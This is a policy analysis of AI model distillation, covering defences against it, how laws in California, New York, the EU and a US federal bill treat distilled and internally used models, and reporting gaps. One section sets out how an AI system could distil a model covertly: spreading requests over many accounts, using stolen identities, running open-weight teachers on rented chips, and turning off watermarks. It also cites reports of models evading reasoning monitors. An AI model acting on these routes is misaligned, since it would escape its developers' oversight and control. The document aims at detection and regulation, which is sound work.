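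Most tests of these defences have assumed a passive student that trains on whatever it receives. Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the student adapt by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. On GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of maths problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's skill than passive tests had suggested. Defences that need more computation also lost much of their apparent advantage over one that needs less. Allouah and colleagues concluded that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

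Real distillers also appear to adapt to defences. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive changes to the answers. The agencies still recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which could at least make the collected data harder to clean.

Secret alterations also affect customers whom the classifier flags by mistake. Anthropic faced this problem in June, when researchers criticised hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5. According to WinBuzzer (2026), the safeguards could alter answers to suspected distillation requests without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports instead that the hidden safeguard covered work on developing frontier language models, while distillation requests openly went to a weaker model. Anthropic agreed to make the hidden safeguard visible. A visible safeguard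 is fairer to customers, but it also lets distillers know when to try something else.

### An AI system that distils in secret

An AI system that needed only a narrow skill would be harder to catch using commercial accounts than the companies were. The s1 model was trained on the best 1,000 of about 59,000 collected answers. Collecting that many through 30 accounts over 30 days would take about 66 requests per account per day, far fewer than Alibaba or Zhipu sent. The accounts might still share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times, which could reveal that they were linked. Identity checks could be a greater obstacle, because the system would have to use a false or stolen identity, find a helper, or buy access from a reseller that doesn't check.

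An AI system could avoid all of these defences by choosing an open-weight teacher and running it on rented chips. No model provider would see the requests, and the system would have access to the teacher's full reasoning and token probabilities. The teacher might be weaker than the best commercial models, but it could still be better than the student at the relevant skill.

An AI system working inside a laboratory wouldn't need false accounts. Collecting large numbers of answers, asking one model to grade another and building training sets are normal work there, so monitoring for the patterns of an outside campaign would mostly flag authorised projects. Hiding reasoning from customers wouldn't help if the system had permission to read it. The laboratory also has good reason not to make its internal answers less useful for training, since it trains its own models on them.

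Unlike an outside investigator, a laboratory has access to the weights of both the teacher and any student it finds on its machines. It could give each approved job its own watermark key and test every new model for traces of jobs that weren't supposed to contribute to it. With 1,000 keys and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per test, the chance of any false alarm would be about 1% per model. These tests would also help if an agent slipped extra data into an approved training set. But an agent that controlled the sampling software could turn the watermark off, and the laboratory couldn't test a student it never found, so it would still need complete records of its compute.

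A laboratory would also need to watch what its agents do with their access. Anthropic automatically reviews its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and separately monitors proposed code changes. OpenAI's controls on internal use are similar to those for outside customers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of its GPT-6.2 system card. He also notes that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's written reasoning to learn why the agent is collecting another model's answers. It could instead require a person to approve each transfer of those answers into a training set, and keep the record of approvals where the agent can't change it.

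## Do laws and reporting duties reach distilled and internal models?

The main AI safety laws enacted as of December 2026 cover a leading company's unreleased models, at least in part, but a distilled model can easily fall outside them. Coverage depends mainly on training compute, and distillation uses very little. New York adopted a clause for distilled models in December 2025 but dropped it in March 2026, before the law took effect.

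### Why laws count training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate dangerous models need a test that a company can apply before it knows what a model can do. Training compute works fairly well because a developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training starts. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

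California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations.

But a student's training compute is a poor measure of what it learned from its teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and 1.2 × 10²¹ for distillation, together about 2% of the American threshold. DeepSeek's student of that size came within about seven points of its teacher on the AIME mathematics test. Distilling the skills of a teacher trained above the threshold could take just as little compute.

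### New York's distillation clause

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of those models, if the compute for the final training run cost more than $5 million at average cloud prices.

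At the prices in the earlier example, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause lowered the threshold for distilled models by a factor of about 28. The clause would still not have covered the example student, which costs about $2.7 million even including pretraining.

The clause had other gaps. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A student might not have counted if it was trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher only grading its answers, or if it had learned just one dangerous skill. The law's duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a small group distilling someone else's model would have had none. The clause would mainly have covered large companies making cheaper versions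 of their own models.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the whole article. The new article defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and drops the distillation clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes Hochul's complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The new version closely follows California's law.

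Both states add up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as the California definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack show. A company that pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold. But neither definition mentions the compute used to train a teacher. If the student starts from the teacher's weights, the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total. If it starts from a separate, smaller model, the total includes only the compute used to train and modify that model, even if the training examples are identical.

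In most cases, the duties also seem not to apply to people who fine-tune a covered open model, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, however, says that fine-tuning and material modifications require closer assessment.

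### Reporting on internal use

The first version of New York's law counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training or evaluating it. A company would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before using the model internally for other work. The final version, like California's law, counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. Developers therefore don't have to publish a transparency report for an unreleased model.

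According to ML Strategies, both laws still apply to frontier models used only inside a company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. In New York the state must agree to the other schedule, while SB 53 lets the developer choose a reasonable one and notify the state.

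New York's quarterly summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. If an internal model became much better at hacking on 2 January 2027, the state might not learn of it until 30 April, almost four months later. At the growth rates discussed earlier, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by then.

The summary also covers only assessments the company has carried out, so a company that hasn't tested an internal model has nothing to summarise, although it may be violating its own framework. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of that kind and up to $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a frontier company. They are also a tenth of what the original law allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

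The model's location could matter too. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such explicit limit. A released model will almost certainly have users in New York, but an internal model that runs in Texas and serves only researchers in San Francisco may have no connection to the state.

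Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or a model that evades control. Faster AI research alone does not meet either definition. A company whose model doubles its pace of research could therefore argue that the model poses no catastrophic risk, and leave the acceleration out of its summary.

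### When an unauthorised training run becomes an incident

Both states also require frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report critical safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, while California allows 15 days. The limit is 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

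The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control and unauthorised modification or theft of a model's weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If an agent secretly fine-tuned a frontier model on its developer's machines and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had used deception to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

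New York's original law would have covered more of these cases. It made the escape of a model's weights, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, reportable even if no one was injured, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The narrower final definition is a serious weakness for catching unnoticed growth in capabilities, because an unauthorised training run is best reported before the resulting model has hurt anyone.

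### How the EU treats synthetic data and modified models

The EU AI Act counts more of the compute behind a student, because its recitals include synthetic data generation in the total along with pretraining and fine-tuning. Generating the data adds little to the example student's total. Even if a teacher the size of R1 used all its 671 billion parameters for every token, writing the training data would take less than 10²² operations. The student's total would still be about a fifth of the EU threshold.

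Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The distillation run in the example uses about 1/1,600, so the group that distilled the student would have no duties as its provider, even if the run added a dangerous skill.

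The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities, reach or other characteristics, but somebody has to notice the model first.

How far the EU's AI Act covers an unreleased model depends largely on whether the company plans to sell it in the EU. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before release. But the Act's main duties begin when the provider places the model on the market. Its recitals exclude models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers build its successor might fit that description. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, asking signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's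 life, including during development.

### Outside audits and the federal bill

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits to duties similar to California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor could check whether a company had assessed its internal models as promised. Such audits would help with authorised models, but not with a student model whose developer the law doesn't cover.

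The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would go further on internal models. Its July 2026 text would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Each organisation would report at least every six months. Loss of control, or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

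The bill defines frontier models by the same 10²⁶ threshold, which officials could raise but not lower. They would have to take better algorithms into account when reviewing it, but better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The bill had not become law by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, was rewriting it to also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement (AI largely building its own successors) and have it audited. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. In late November, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Trahan had released an outline but not the full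 text. A new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could stop New York from reviving its old clause on distillation. Trahan's outline would instead let stronger state laws stand.

### Two models under these rules

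In the first of two hypothetical cases, a small group makes the example student by distilling a stronger model into a downloaded one, then puts it online. In the second, a company with revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only for AI research, in offices in California and New York.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Distilled student | Unreleased internal model |
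|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No report | Risk summary every three months, and incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No report | Risk summary every three months, and incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | No report from the group, unless the Commission designates the student | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, if the company plans to sell the model in the EU |
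| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Not law | No report | Risk summary every three months, and incidents within 72 hours, to the Commerce Department |

The company is also preparing for more active enforcement in New York. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a new AI enforcement unit a week later (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no enforceable duty for either model.

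The student would fall outside these rules even if the large company had made it. The company's framework has to cover its frontier models, and a separately pretrained student below 10²⁶ operations isn't one. The company would have to report on the teacher but not on the student, even though the student might have lost some of the teacher's safeguards.

### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Lawmakers could regulate developers by size and cover every potentially dangerous model that a large company makes. This would include the student models it distills, and the company could hardly claim to lack the staff to test them. However, small groups and thieves would remain outside the rules. Revenue is also a poor measure of size for a company that does research but sells little. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in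 revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent $2 billion and had no customers would not qualify. In New York it would have to report incidents, but not publish a framework or send quarterly summaries.

A law could instead cover any model that reaches a certain level of ability, however its developer trained it. Such a law would come closest to regulating what lawmakers care about, and it would treat distillation and AI-assisted research alike. But developers would have to test their models to know whether the law applied, and those that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to test badly. The results can also be too uncertain to support a legal rule. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, so a legal threshold of 40 hours would have covered the model only under the higher estimate.

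The third option is to cover models descended from a covered model, as New York first tried to do. If any training on a frontier model's answers counted as descent, the law could reach almost every new language model, because web pages now contain so much AI-written text. A minimum cost would avoid this but would exempt cheaply trained students such as s1, whose training cost about $14 at the prices used earlier. Regulators would also struggle to prove descent when a developer denied it, since tests of a finished student rarely identify its teacher.

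Tracing a model back to the one it was distilled from is much easier when a company distils its own models, because it has the records. A reasonable rule would therefore require large developers to list every model distilled from their covered models and report how they tested it, even if it falls below the compute threshold. New York's office might be able to introduce part of this rule itself, since the final law lets it consider additional reporting requirements, but it can't change the definition of a frontier model.

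Such a rule would do little about a small group that distils a downloaded model. The group may not know it has crossed a legal line, and a regulator may not know the group exists. Rules for the companies that release the starting model or sell access to the teacher are more likely to work, because regulators can find those companies.
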